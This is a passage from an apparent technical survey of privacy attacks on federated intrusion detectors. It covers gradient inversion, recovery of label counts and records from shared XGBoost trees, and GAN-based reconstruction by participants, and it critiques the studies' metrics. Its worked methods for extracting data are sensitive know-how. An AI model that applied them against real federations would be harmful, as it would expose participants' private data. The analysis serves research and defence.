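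Recovery would be much harder at the training batch size of 1,000 records. The KDD99 network's gradient contains 16,505 numbers, one for each parameter, while 1,000 records with 41 features each contain 41,000 unknown values. The gradient alone cannot generally determine all of them, although knowing which values are possible would narrow the choice. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi obtains at most one record from each first-layer neuron, which would limit it to 82 of the 1,000 records. On HARUS, it recovered only 2% of a batch of 1,024 when the server did not alter the model. Even a few exact records could expose a participant, but the near-perfect scores apply to a participant that sends the server a separate gradient for every record.

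## When recovery works and when it fails

Recovering records tends to be harder for the server in ordinary training than in the tests where Chen and colleagues recovered them almost perfectly, because participants average over larger batches, often take many steps before sending an update, and work on a model that is already fairly accurate. Some of these differences matter less for a small detector than for a large image model.

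### Batch size and local steps

A larger batch gives the attacker more unknown values to recover from a gradient of the same length. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the error of gradient inversion. Part of the bound remains however long the search runs, and this part grows with the square root of both the batch size and the number of values in each record, so going from 16 records to 64 doubles it. The proof assumes that the mismatch between gradients varies smoothly and has a single minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining the trend than for predicting the outcome of a particular attack.

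When a client takes several local steps, its update usually draws on more records, and the model changes between batches. The server has the model it sent and the one it got back, but it must estimate the intermediate models, which depend on the records it is trying to recover.

In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their attack, FedLeak, on microscope images of lung and colon tissue, varying the batch size and the number of local steps separately. The table shows both series, scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. A higher PSNR means the recovered image is closer to the original. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a PSNR of 20 corresponds to a typical error of 0.10 and a PSNR of 10 to an error of 0.32.

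| Images behind the update | All in one batch | In successive batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.40 | 18.40 |
| 32 | 17.73 | 16.74 |
| 64 | 16.06 | 15.57 |
| 128 | not reported | 14.34 |
| 192 | not reported | 13.55 |

Spreading the same number of images over several steps lowered the quality of the recovered images by between half a decibel and one decibel. At 64 images, most of the loss in quality came from the larger number of images.

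The division method can work even when the model changes between local steps. Suppose that over two steps a first-layer neuron responds only to the flow (0.2, 0.8), with a bias gradient of 0.5 in the first step and 0.3 in the second. The weight gradients are then (0.10, 0.40) and (0.06, 0.24). The server receives only the sums, 0.8 and (0.16, 0.64), but their ratio is still (0.2, 0.8) because the flow's values are the same in both steps. This holds for plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular training method that rescales each parameter's gradient separately, would distort the ratio. Extra records also make it less likely that a neuron responds to only one of them.

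Rey and colleagues tried two schedules. In one, participants send their model after every batch of eight records, which is close to the conditions under which attacks on tabular data succeed. In the other, they train for several epochs before sending it, which is far from those conditions.

After many steps of local training, label counts are easier to recover than records. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) describes a method for estimating them. The server runs invented records through the model it sent and the model it received, and computes the average probability each model gives to every class. It assumes these averages changed linearly during training, so it can estimate them at each step in between. It then uses these estimates to work out the label counts much as it would for a single batch. A company that trains for a whole epoch before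 sending an update may therefore still reveal roughly how much of its traffic was hostile.

### The stage of training

As a model trains, its errors shrink and its gradients become more alike from record to record. Guo and colleagues argue that this similarity makes the search fail, because many different records then fit the observed gradient about equally well. Repeated labels have the same effect. A batch full of packets from one flood attack should therefore be hard to separate into individual packets, although recovering just a typical packet would still reveal the kind of attack to the server.

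Training the network sometimes reduces the quality of recovered images only modestly. Fan and colleagues recovered batches of 32 tissue images with a PSNR of 19.62 from a randomly initialised network and 17.73 from one already trained on other images. Quality declined very little after the first several rounds.

A server that stores every update can also try to recover records from a participant's first one, so those records stay exposed however accurate the detector later becomes. Records of a new kind of attack may be exposed even when the detector is mature, because it may misclassify them badly, and a badly misclassified record produces a large gradient among many small ones. These are probably the records a company would least like to reveal.

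### Network type and normalisation

Larger networks have longer gradients, which give the server more equations to work with. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, replacing a ten-layer network with a 34-layer network from the same family raised the PSNR from 17.73 to 18.92 at a batch size of 32, and making the ten-layer network five times wider raised it to 19.41. The type of network mattered more, as the attack reached only 15.64 against a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them.

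Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to make training smoother, also affect recovery. The most common kind, batch normalisation, subtracts the current batch's average and divides by its spread. Every intermediate value then depends on the whole batch, which makes the calculation harder for the server to reverse. After training, the layer uses stored averages instead and becomes a fixed rescaling, which is much easier to reverse.

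In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues compared two versions of an 18-layer image network that differ mainly in whether normalisation comes before or after the main operation in each block. They recovered recognisable images from the first version but none from the second. When they switched the second version to stored averages, they could recover images from it too.

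However, batch normalisation can also leak information. Participants often send its stored averages along with the other parameters. By default, each new stored average is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the current batch's average. If the server sent out 0.40 and got back 0.43, the batch's average was 10 × 0.43 − 9 × 0.40 = 0.70. Valadi and colleagues used this calculation, which is exact after a single local step, to strengthen their attack. If a detector normalised the traffic features themselves, the server could calculate the batch average of every feature, such as the mean number of bytes sent, without any search.

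### What the server knows beforehand

The more the server knows in advance, the less it has to recover. Most experiments give it the labels as well as the training settings. Attacks on images can also reject noisy solutions, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Traffic records lack this smoothness because the order of their columns is arbitrary, but they have other constraints. For example, the protocol must be one of a few values, and a flow with no packets cannot contain any bytes.

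Some attacks use a generator that has learned what typical data look like. Guo and colleagues consider most of these a small threat because they depend on a suitable generator or a separate collection of similar data. Attacks that search only the outputs of a ready-made generator recover data with the right general content rather than the original data. This would be a serious weakness for attacks on network traffic. A generator trained on public attack data could produce a believable port scan from almost any gradient, and the result would reveal little about the participant's own records.

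Valadi and colleagues tested how much such prior knowledge can help by starting the search from the real image with varying amounts of noise added. For two networks adapted to small images, the search found the image from any starting point, so the information came from the gradient itself. For three others, the recovered image was no better than the starting point.

### The dispute over image models

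Valadi and colleagues found that recovery mostly failed even when the attacker had nearly every advantage available to an honest-but-curious server: one image per gradient, one local step and known labels. They attacked five modern image classifiers of standard design, making at least 30 attempts on each with tuned settings, and used the image that was easiest to recover out of five candidates. They recovered recognisable structure from only one network, Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to near noise. They recovered nothing usable from three networks that locate objects in images when those networks were in their normal training mode.

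Zhu, Huang and Xie reached a similar conclusion by running nine published attacks inside complete federated training. Many worked well on a gradient from a single image or a simple average of several. None worked effectively once participants averaged gradients over batches and updated their models several times. The most successful attack needed the server to insert extra layers into the model, which seriously harmed its training.

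Fan and colleagues attribute earlier failures to recover data to weak attacks rather than to the federated setting. Their attack, FedLeak, matches only the half of the gradient with the largest values and damps each adjustment to avoid overshooting. On small photographs in batches of 16, it reached a PSNR of 23.06, while three older attacks stayed below 11.3. The team then simulated 100 participants under realistic conditions, which they chose by reviewing federated learning studies and industrial software. In the hardest setting without added defences, where each participant took 12 local steps on batches of 16, three volunteers judged that 20.40% of the recovered images strongly matched the originals in content. The figure for a rival attack was 0.35%, even though it was given information about the participants' type of data.

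A success rate of one in five is a serious leak if the images are medical. But the researchers paired each original with the most similar recovered image, which a real attacker could not do without the originals. FedLeak also stopped working when the server could see only the combined update of three participants, representing 576 images.

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu, Huang and Xie wrote before FedLeak appeared, and Valadi and colleagues did not test it. Most of FedLeak's results come from a ten-layer network, much simpler than the networks that resisted the attacks Valadi and colleagues tested. The results for vision transformers are harder to reconcile, since FedLeak reached a PSNR of 15.64 with 32 images, while Valadi and colleagues recovered only noise with one. Part of that score may reflect overall colour, because tissue slides look much alike and a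 correct background raises PSNR.

This reflects a disagreement about why attacks fail. Fan and colleagues think the gradient contains the information needed to recover a record, and that older attacks searched badly. They cite a theorem that two different single records cannot produce the same gradient in a network that begins with at least two fully connected layers, unless the error signal at those layers is zero. Valadi and colleagues believe that the gradient often lacks the information. Their main evidence is a test that moves from random noise towards the real image in small steps. At each step, they checked whether any of ten random moves reduced the mismatch more than the move towards the image did. For the object-locating networks in training mode, at least one random move did so in 88% to 97% of cases.

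That result shows that a search starting from noise gets almost no guidance from the gradient, but the gradient may still identify the image. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments support their interpretation without establishing it. This matters for intrusion detection because the exact methods recover records by dividing gradients, which requires no guidance, so they may still work on a detector when every search fails.

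### A server that alters the model

The attacks described so far assume that the server follows the rules, but a malicious server can alter the model it sends out. For example, it can set the first two layers so that the neurons all compute the same weighted sum of the features but respond above different thresholds. Neighbouring neurons then respond to nearly the same records, and subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's leaves only the contribution of records between the two thresholds. If there is only one such record, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers it, even from a large batch.

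In Robbing the Fed, the most successful attack in the tests by Zhu, Huang and Xie, the server alters the model's architecture. Guo and colleagues found that such alterations can work regardless of batch size and the number of local steps, so large batches and many local steps, which best protect participants from an honest server, give little protection here. The success of attacks that change only the model's parameters still depends on the type of network and how far training has progressed.

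The usual reply is that participants would notice an altered model. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that they can detect alterations strong enough to be effective. Guo and colleagues also call these attacks easy to detect, and advise participants to check the structure and parameters of every model they receive before training it. An inserted layer is obvious to anyone who compares the model with the agreed design, and altered parameters can leave unusual patterns in the model or its gradients.

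These checks won't protect a home router that accepts each new model automatically unless its software runs them. Many detectors also already begin with the fully connected layers that Robbing the Fed would otherwise have to insert. The server might then need to change only the parameters, which a check of the structure would miss. Participants could still test each new model on their own labelled records, since a detector altered to leak data would probably classify traffic badly. This test wouldn't work in the first round, when every model classifies badly, so participants would need to agree on the starting parameters beforehand.

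### From images to traffic

Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply beyond images. They warn against applying them to small networks with low-resolution inputs, which resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. In their own tests, SwinV2-T resisted the attack at its standard resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, but images were fully recoverable from a version adapted to 32 by 32 pixels. Even images that small contain 3,072 values, far more than a traffic record.

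A small network's gradient contains few numbers, so batch size is decisive for recovery. Chen and colleagues trained their detectors on batches of 1,000 records but attacked gradients from batches of 1, 5 and 10. For KDD99, the gradient has enough numbers to determine at most about 400 records. In the bound by Guo and colleagues, the part of the error that searching cannot remove is ten times as large for a batch of 1,000 records as for a batch of 10.

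The attack results in *FedDef* therefore apply to a different system from the one whose accuracy the paper reports. The evidence suggests that the detector, as Chen and colleagues trained it, would leak less, perhaps a few unusual records and the approximate proportions of the labels.

Image scores can also overstate the risk to traffic data, because an attack that succeeds on images might produce useless traffic records. A photograph with a typical error of 0.12 per pixel is still recognisable. The same error in a scaled byte count could turn an ordinary web request into one of the largest transfers in the data, because most flows have values close to zero.

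### A regulator's assessment

In 2022 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) had to judge such risks before the research was settled. It was advising two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, on a federated model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Like a traffic detector, the model used tabular records, with columns such as sex, age and length of stay.

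IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* ("Federated machine learning between two healthcare providers", 2023) concluded that the local model's weights might "remember" patient data, and that one provider could then extract the other's data from the combined model. IMY's English summary calls this "possible, albeit cumbersome". The providers estimated that extraction would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY therefore treated exchanging weights as disclosing personal data, which needs a legal basis. Patient data are also generally secret under Swedish law. IMY said its conclusion does not cover every form of federated learning.

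According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended as a result. They describe the risk as gradient inversion, but IMY names two different attacks, which a provider would carry out on the finished global model. One tests whether a particular patient was in the training data, and the other tries to reconstruct patients' data from the model's predictions.

Nobody demonstrated either attack. The project used no real patient data, and the assessment relied on the providers' own account of what might be possible. IMY's reasoning about the reconstruction attack is also weak. It describes an attacker who adjusts an invented patient until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, then infers that such a patient was probably in the training data. However, a model can make equally confident predictions for patients who were not in that data. The legal conclusion is easier to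 defend, because IMY asked only whether it could rule out a disclosure.

The Swedish position has since become more favourable. *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), or "A stronger capacity for modern data sharing", is the report of a government inquiry, Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen. It recommends that public bodies use privacy-enhancing technologies more, including federated learning, and treats them as safeguards that the law already allows. These are only proposals, and IMY has not withdrawn its 2023 assessment. The inquiry cites that assessment when it warns that models may retain personal data, and says that federated learning needs to be combined with other protections.

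## Leakage from shared decision trees

Gradient inversion works on neural networks, but many detectors for traffic and malware are ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree puts each record through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, such as whether a flow lasted more than two seconds. The record ends up in a leaf, which holds a score. Participants who train such a detector together exchange trees, or the sums from which the algorithm builds them. Anyone can read these without inverting a gradient, and one participant can use them to work out how many malicious records another holds and roughly what those records look like.

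### Why detectors use trees

Decision trees suit tabular data and take little computation to train. In *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026) compared XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles, with TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, on 1.2 million records of 5G traffic. On a test set of about 243,000 records, XGBoost missed 54 attacks and raised 11 false alarms, while TabNet missed 126 and raised 8. Training XGBoost took less than a fifth of the processor time needed for TabNet.

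Tree ensembles are usually only slightly more accurate than neural networks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) tested seven classifiers on four intrusion datasets, and the best tree ensemble beat the best neural network by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of F1 score. Trees also handle skewed features well, because a split, for example at 1,000 bytes, depends only on the order of the values. The baseline malware detectors in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 3.2 million files, use LightGBM, a library similar to XGBoost.

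*An Interpretable Federated Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Framework* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced FedForest, which brings such trees into federated learning. Each participant trains trees on its own data and uploads them. The server selects some of these trees and distributes them to the participants. Each participant runs its records through the selected trees and returns the outputs with the labels, which the server uses to train the final classifier. FedForest was more accurate than federated averaging of neural networks on all four datasets, from 79.6% against 76.9% on encrypted DNS traffic to 86.8% against 56.8% on darknet traffic. Dong and colleagues state that the uploaded trees contain no "reversible information" because each node holds only a threshold, but trees in XGBoost's standard format contain considerably more.

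### What a boosted tree contains

XGBoost and LightGBM both use boosting. Training starts by giving every record the same probability of being malicious, then adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left. A record's score is a starting value plus the weights of the leaves it reaches, one in each tree. The logistic function, $\sigma$, converts the score into a probability.

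Before building a tree, the algorithm calculates two numbers for each record:

$$g_i = p_i - y_i, \qquad h_i = p_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the record's current probability, and $y_i$ is 1 if the record is malicious and 0 if it is benign. These are the first and second derivatives of the error with respect to the record's score. The first gives the direction of the correction, and the second helps to set its size. The algorithm tries thresholds on every feature, adds up both derivatives on each side and keeps the split that most reduces the error. When it stops splitting, each leaf gets the weight

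$$w = -\eta\,\frac{G}{H + \lambda}$$

where $G$ and $H$ are the sums of $g_i$ and $h_i$ over the records in the leaf, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is a setting that keeps the weights small.

A detector needs only the splits, the leaf weights and the starting value to classify traffic. But according to XGBoost's *Introduction to Model IO*, a saved model also includes the sum $H$ for every node. XGBoost's demonstration script *model_parser.py* prints these sums as "cover". Whoever receives the tree can then calculate $G$ from $H$ and the leaf weight, because the participants normally share $\eta$ and $\lambda$.

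### Counting the records in a leaf

Suppose a two-class detector starts at a probability of 0.5. In the first tree, every record has a second derivative of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its first derivative is −0.5 if the record is malicious and 0.5 if it is benign.

One leaf has $H = 10$ and a weight of 0.109, with $\eta = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$. It must hold 10 / 0.25 = 40 records. The weight formula gives $G$ = −(0.109 / 0.3) × 11, or about −4. If $m$ of the 40 records are malicious, then

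$$-0.5\,m + 0.5\,(40 - m) = -4, \qquad m = 24$$

The leaf therefore holds 24 malicious and 16 benign records. Adding the counts from all the leaves gives the number of records the participant trained on and the share that was malicious. If the tree used only a random sample of the records, the counts cover only that sample.

The starting probability need not be 0.5. XGBoost's *Intercept* explains that since version 2.0, the library has estimated it from the labels unless the user sets it. At a starting probability of 0.1, each record would contribute 0.09, so a sum of 10 would mean about 111 records. An attacker can read the starting probability from the model file, so this does not make the attack harder. If a participant's software estimates it from that participant's labels alone, it also gives some indication of how much of their data is malicious.

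### From counts to records

The path to a leaf limits the values its records can have. Suppose the path first selects flows with more than 900 packets per second, then those with a mean packet size below 120 bytes. An attacker can write down 40 rows, label 24 of them malicious, and give every row a rate and mean size within those limits. The duration remains unknown until a later tree splits on it.

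Later trees are harder for the attacker to use because the records no longer all have the same predicted probability. Records in this leaf now have a probability of $\sigma(0.109) = 0.527$, so each malicious one adds −0.473 to the next tree's first-derivative sums and each benign one adds 0.527. Records from other leaves add different amounts. The attacker must work out which leaf of the next tree each record reached.

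Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues (2025), in *TimberStrike*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if row $i$ goes to leaf $j$ and 0 otherwise. A solver looks for the assignment that minimises

$$\sum_j \left[\left(\sum_i x_{ij}\,g_i - G_j\right)^2 + \left(\sum_i x_{ij}\,h_i - H_j\right)^2\right]$$

Each row must go to exactly one leaf, and its known bounds must allow it to get there. For example, a row with more than 900 packets per second cannot reach a leaf for flows below 500. Each new tree narrows the bounds, and the attack updates the probabilities before using the next one.

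### Five systems and two medical datasets

The attacker in TimberStrike is an honest-but-curious participant, and the server is trustworthy. The attacker needs the trees in readable form, the sums $G$ and $H$ or a way to calculate them, and the training settings. Di Gennaro and colleagues tested the attack on five systems, with three participants training 100 trees together. Three of the systems were built on Flower, a common framework for federated learning.

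| System | What participants exchange | Whose records the attack rebuilds | Stroke data, % of values recovered | Diabetes data, % of values recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedXGBllr | Complete ensembles, each trained alone, in the first round | One participant's | 84.3–87.5 | 65.9–68.2 |
| Flower, bagging | A new tree from every participant in each round | One participant's | 76.0–82.6 | 56.6–64.8 |
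| Flower, cyclic | A new tree from one participant at a time | One participant's | 73.1–83.3 | 54.5–62.7 |
| NVFlare | Sums of derivatives for ranges of each feature, which the server adds up and returns | All participants' together | 82.1–86.9 | 64.4–67.9 |
| FedTree | The same sums, from which the server builds the tree and returns its nodes with $G$ and $H$ | All participants' together | 84.9–87.6 | 71.7–73.4 |

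The ranges cover trees from three to eight levels deep. The stroke dataset describes 5,110 people, mostly with categorical features such as type of work. The diabetes dataset has 728 records with numerical features, which were harder to recover, as Vero and colleagues had found for neural networks.

The percentages are shares of individual feature values recovered, so 85% does not mean that the attack fully recovered 85% of records. Di Gennaro and colleagues first paired each rebuilt record with an original to get the best overall match. They then counted a number as correct if it fell within about a third of a standard deviation of the true value. Their headline range, 73.05% to 95.63%, mixes two measures, because the upper figure covers only the five most important columns of the stroke data, four of them categorical.

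They also report no score for guessing, which got more than half of the features right in tests by Vero and colleagues. Pairing records favourably would raise the score for guessing here too. In the stroke data, only 4.87% of the people had suffered a stroke, so the researchers generated artificial cases to balance the classes. Nearly half of the records available for the attack to recover would therefore have been artificial, which raises a further doubt about the result.

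Most of the recovered values came from the first tree. On the stroke data, it yielded between 69.7% and 79.2% of values, and later trees added 7.19 percentage points on average. On the diabetes data, later trees added only 1.97 points, and they made the average result worse for the two Flower methods that mix participants' trees. With these methods, the attacker must recognise one participant's trees from round to round by the similarity of their second-derivative sums, and a wrong match corrupts the bounds.

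In FedTree, increasing the number of participants from three to 30 barely changed the share of values the attacker recovered, apart from a small initial drop. FedTree adds up the participants' sums, which gives approximately the same tree as pooling their records would. The attacker can still rebuild records but cannot tell which participant owns them.

### Noise and a possible repair

Encrypting updates on their way to the server would not stop this attack, because every participant receives the finished trees. Di Gennaro and colleagues therefore tested differential privacy, which adds random noise to the sums that participants send. They extended FedTree's existing code to support this and used the diabetes data. The table gives averages over the six tree depths. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative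 one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| $\varepsilon$ for each set of sums | Model's F1 | Model's AUC | % recovered from the first tree | % recovered by the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.601 | 0.810 | 65.5 | 72.8 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.781 | 60.7 | 70.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.481 | 0.650 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| 0.125 | 0.448 | 0.605 | 60.3 | 54.4 |

The lightest noise reduced the F1 score noticeably but hardly affected the attack. The heaviest noise left the model little better than chance, yet an attacker who stopped after the first tree could still recover 60.3% of values. This figure barely changed as the noise increased, so much of it may come from values that would be easy to guess anyway. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that noise does not fully stop the attack because it still recovers more than half of the values, but that threshold means little without a score for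 guessing to compare it with.

An attacker who accounted for the noise might do better than TimberStrike, which has no model of it. Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack on random forests, which are ensembles of trees trained independently of each other. The attack uses knowledge of how differential privacy altered the forest to find the most likely training data.

Di Gennaro and colleagues propose a different repair, which they have not tested. The server would send participants only the chosen splits and leaf weights, and withhold $G$ and $H$. In the worked example, a weight of 0.109 would then fit 24 malicious and 16 benign records, but also 11 and 7, or 37 and 25. Participants could no longer work out the exact count, but the splits would still reveal the bounds. The repair suits FedTree, where the server builds the trees, but not NVFlare, where participants need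 the sums to choose the splits.

### From patients to network traffic

Neither dataset concerned security, but the method of counting records in a leaf applies unchanged to detectors because it depends on the training algorithm and the file format. A company that shared its first XGBoost tree in the standard format would reveal how many malicious records it had trained on. For detectors that distinguish types of attack, boosting trains one tree per class in each round. Di Gennaro and colleagues derived the corresponding formulas, which would give a count for each type of attack, but did not test them.

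FedForest would expose some of this to other participants, since the server distributes the selected trees. Its participants blank out 10% of their feature values and change 20% of their labels at random before training, so the counts would describe the altered data. The server learns about labels without an attack, because participants tell it how many records they hold of each attack type before training begins and later send a label with each record's outputs.

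Recovering individual records is less likely to carry over. FedForest's largest test had about 51,000 training records per participant. A tree with 64 leaves would put about 800 of them in each leaf on average, and TimberStrike's solver would have to place all 51,000 again for every later tree. Di Gennaro and colleagues had to limit the solver to ten minutes per tree on their much smaller datasets. At this scale, the attack would probably produce only broad profiles of groups of flows.

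This measure of success, like the privacy score that Chen and colleagues used, could mislead when applied to network traffic. A few very large transfers can greatly inflate the standard deviation of a byte count, so a tolerance of one third of the standard deviation could cover nearly every ordinary flow.

App data may be more exposed than traffic data. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues reconstructed the training data of ordinary random forests completely or almost completely, using only information that common software libraries make available. Their method generally needs binary features to reconstruct data exactly. Traffic statistics are rarely binary, but all the Android features that Gálvez and colleagues used are. The forests that Ferry and colleagues studied were not federated, but participants who shared such forests in full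 would give each other the same information.

Some leaves may contain only a few records, even in a large traffic dataset. If a participant's few records of an unusual attack end up in a leaf of their own, every other participant can see from the tree how many there were and the bounds on their packet rates and sizes.

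## What one participant can learn about another

Participants that share decision trees can read one another's trees directly. When a federation trains a neural network, each participant usually receives only the global model, which averages everyone's contributions. But it receives a new version every round, and each version depends on the other participants' data. Even without access to the server, a curious participant can compare successive versions, test the model on records of its own choosing, or send updates that make the others' training reveal more about their data.

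### Comparing two versions of the global model

In a federation of two, a participant can subtract its own contribution to obtain the other's update, then attack it with the same methods as an honest-but-curious server. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this subtraction for the change between two consecutive global models. In a larger federation, the remainder combines the updates of all the other participants. If nine others each train on a batch of 32 records, the remainder depends on 288 records, with no indication of which record belongs to which participant. FedLeak failed even on the combined update of three participants.

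Some models leak information even when participants' updates are combined. Bai and colleagues describe an attack by Melis and others on networks that begin with an embedding layer, which is a table with a separate row of parameters for each word or symbol. Training changes only the rows for symbols that occur in the data, so an attacker can see from the changed rows which symbols the other participants had. The attack worked between two participants with small batches. It does not apply to the numeric features that most traffic detectors use. A detector like DÏoT, which turns traffic into a string of symbols, might be vulnerable if its network began with an embedding layer.

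In *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered images in federations of 10 to 50 participants, but about a fifth of the participants were malicious and manipulated the global model first.

### Training a generator against the global model

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) introduced an attack that does not need any participant's individual update. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into synthetic records, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator normally has to be trained on real examples, but in federated learning the attacker can use the global model as the discriminator, because the victim has already trained it on real examples.

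Suppose the attacker holds records of web attacks and wants to know what another participant's botnet traffic looks like.

1. The participants agree on a model and a list of labels. The attacker therefore knows that there is a class called "bot", although it has no records of it.
2. Everyone trains normally until the global model is reasonably accurate.
3. The attacker copies the latest global model and trains a generator to produce records that the copy classifies as bot traffic.
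4. It labels some of these synthetic records as web attacks, adds them to its own data, trains on the mixture and sends its update as usual.
5. The victim trains on its real bot traffic and sends its update. The server averages the updates and returns a new global model, and the attacker goes back to step 3.

In its simplest form, step 3 is a search for generator parameters that minimise

$$-\sum_{j} \log f_{\text{bot}}\big(g(z_j)\big)$$

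where $z_j$ is a set of random numbers, $g(z_j)$ is the synthetic record that the generator makes from it, and $f_{\text{bot}}$ is the probability of bot traffic according to the global model. The sum is small when the model is confident that all the synthetic records are bot traffic. Gradient inversion adjusts one record until it fits an observed gradient, whereas this method adjusts a generator that can then produce any number of records.

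The false labels in step 4 are meant to draw out more detail. For example, the global model may have learned only that bot traffic consists of long connections with small packets. The generator produces crude records that fit this description, and the attacker's update trains the global model to label them as web attacks. The model then misclassifies the victim's real bot traffic. When the victim next trains, it corrects the error using whatever distinguishes its real records from the crude ones, perhaps a regular interval between packets. The next global model reflects that interval, and the generator can learn it from the model.

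Hitaj and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits and on photographs of 40 people's faces. They considered one generated face essentially indistinguishable from the victim's photograph, although it was not a copy. They concluded that collaborative training could be less private than giving all the data to a central service, because any participant can attack any other, whereas only the service can misuse data held centrally.

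They also accepted that some people would not consider the results a privacy violation. If the victim holds ordinary medical records, the generator produces ordinary-looking records, and the attacker may learn nothing of interest. But if all the victim's patients have cancer, the invented patients all have cancer too, which may be a serious leak.

The face dataset suits the attack unusually well because each class is one person, so a typical example looks like that person. A class called "DDoS" contains floods that probably resemble those in public datasets, and the attacker already knows from the label that someone may have recorded one. Benign traffic from a single company would be a more revealing target, because it describes that company. But if fifty companies contribute to one "benign" class, the generator learns from a mixture of all their traffic.

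### Results on two intrusion datasets

Jin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A privacy-enhanced secure federated intrusion detection method*, ran the attack on federated intrusion detectors, mainly to test a defence called PEFID. The table gives their results without the defence. In the first six rows, each participant held one class of traffic, and the attacker began halfway through training, using 1,000 synthetic records. In the last two rows, six honest participants held uneven mixtures of classes, and the attacker, who had no data, joined by uploading random parameters.

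| Dataset | Attacker's own class | Target class | Synthetic records assigned to the target class | Accuracy of the federated detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Reconnaissance | Generic | 63.44% | 51.16% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Exploits | DoS | 47.85% | 51.16% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Exploits | Reconnaissance | 37.87% | 51.16% |
| CICIDS2018 | Web attacks | Infiltration | 77.21% | 63.38% |
| CICIDS2018 | Web attacks | Bot | 74.39% | 63.17% |
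| CICIDS2018 | DoS | DDoS | 39.75% | 62.57% |
| UNSW-NB15, mixed classes | None | Generic | 78.73% | 72.05% |
| UNSW-NB15, mixed classes | None | DoS | 53.81% | 72.46% |

Jin and colleagues obtained the percentages for synthetic records by training a separate detector on pooled data and counting how many synthetic records it placed in the target class. Random assignment among the six UNSW-NB15 classes they used would give about 17%, so the generator had learned something in every case. It did best on classes with many training records. Generic had 40,000 and Reconnaissance about 10,500, while DDoS in CICIDS2018 had only 1,641.

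The attack was also hard to notice, because it had no visible effect on the detector's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and lowered it by about 1% in the worst case on CICIDS2018. The last two rows suggest that an attacker only needs to join the federation, since an attacker with no traffic of its own did better than the attackers that held a class. This is probably because the global model was more accurate when the participants held mixed data. In that setting, however, several participants held the target class, so the synthetic records did not describe any single participant.

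The detectors were poor. About 46% of the UNSW-NB15 test records are normal traffic, so a detector that labeled every record normal would score 46%, only five percentage points below the detector in the first three rows. Chen and colleagues reached 74.6% on the same dataset with all ten classes. The results may not carry over to a detector accurate enough to deploy. A better detector could be more exposed, because the generator can learn only what the global model has learned.

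The measure is also weak because a classifier must assign every record to some class, even a record that resembles no real traffic. Hitaj and colleagues make this objection to older attacks that search for inputs a finished model accepts, citing experiments in which a network classified a random-looking image as an airplane. The same objection applies here. Jin and colleagues also scored the synthetic records with a detector that had the same structure as the one used to train the generator, so the two detectors may share some errors.

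Jin and colleagues state that their measure covers only the similarity of features, and that further analysis is needed to judge whether actual samples could be restored. They also removed the protocol, service and connection state from UNSW-NB15 because these are not numeric, so even a perfect synthetic record would lack some of the most useful facts about a connection.

### Looking for the original records

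Imitating a class is much easier than recovering a record. A generator that produces believable port scans has learned what port scans have in common. To recover a record, it would have to reproduce one particular scan from the victim's data, with the right duration and number of packets. Only then would the attacker learn about an event on the victim's network.

In *Can Federated Network Traffic Classification Protect Private Dataset?*, Zhang and Ye (2025) looked for such matches. Their model identifies which application produced a piece of traffic. Internet providers use this information to give some applications priority. The model does not detect attacks, but its input is similar to that of models that do. Each record has 500 values, and the researchers removed the first 24 bytes as a header.

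The public data covered seven applications, including Netflix, YouTube and Skype. Two honest participants started with these data. One then gradually replaced its Netflix records with newer ones from the researchers' laboratory, and the other did the same with YouTube. Traffic from both applications had changed so much that a model trained on the public data could not classify the new records. The attacker had only public data and removed the target application's records. It joined after the replacement, trained a generator against the global model and added the generator's synthetic records to its own training data.

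For each application, the attacker generated 500 synthetic records, which the researchers compared with the 1,450 private ones. On a two-dimensional map, the synthetic records overlapped with the private ones and were separate from the public ones. This is good evidence that the attacker could imitate the private records and had learned how the applications' traffic had changed, without having any of the new traffic.

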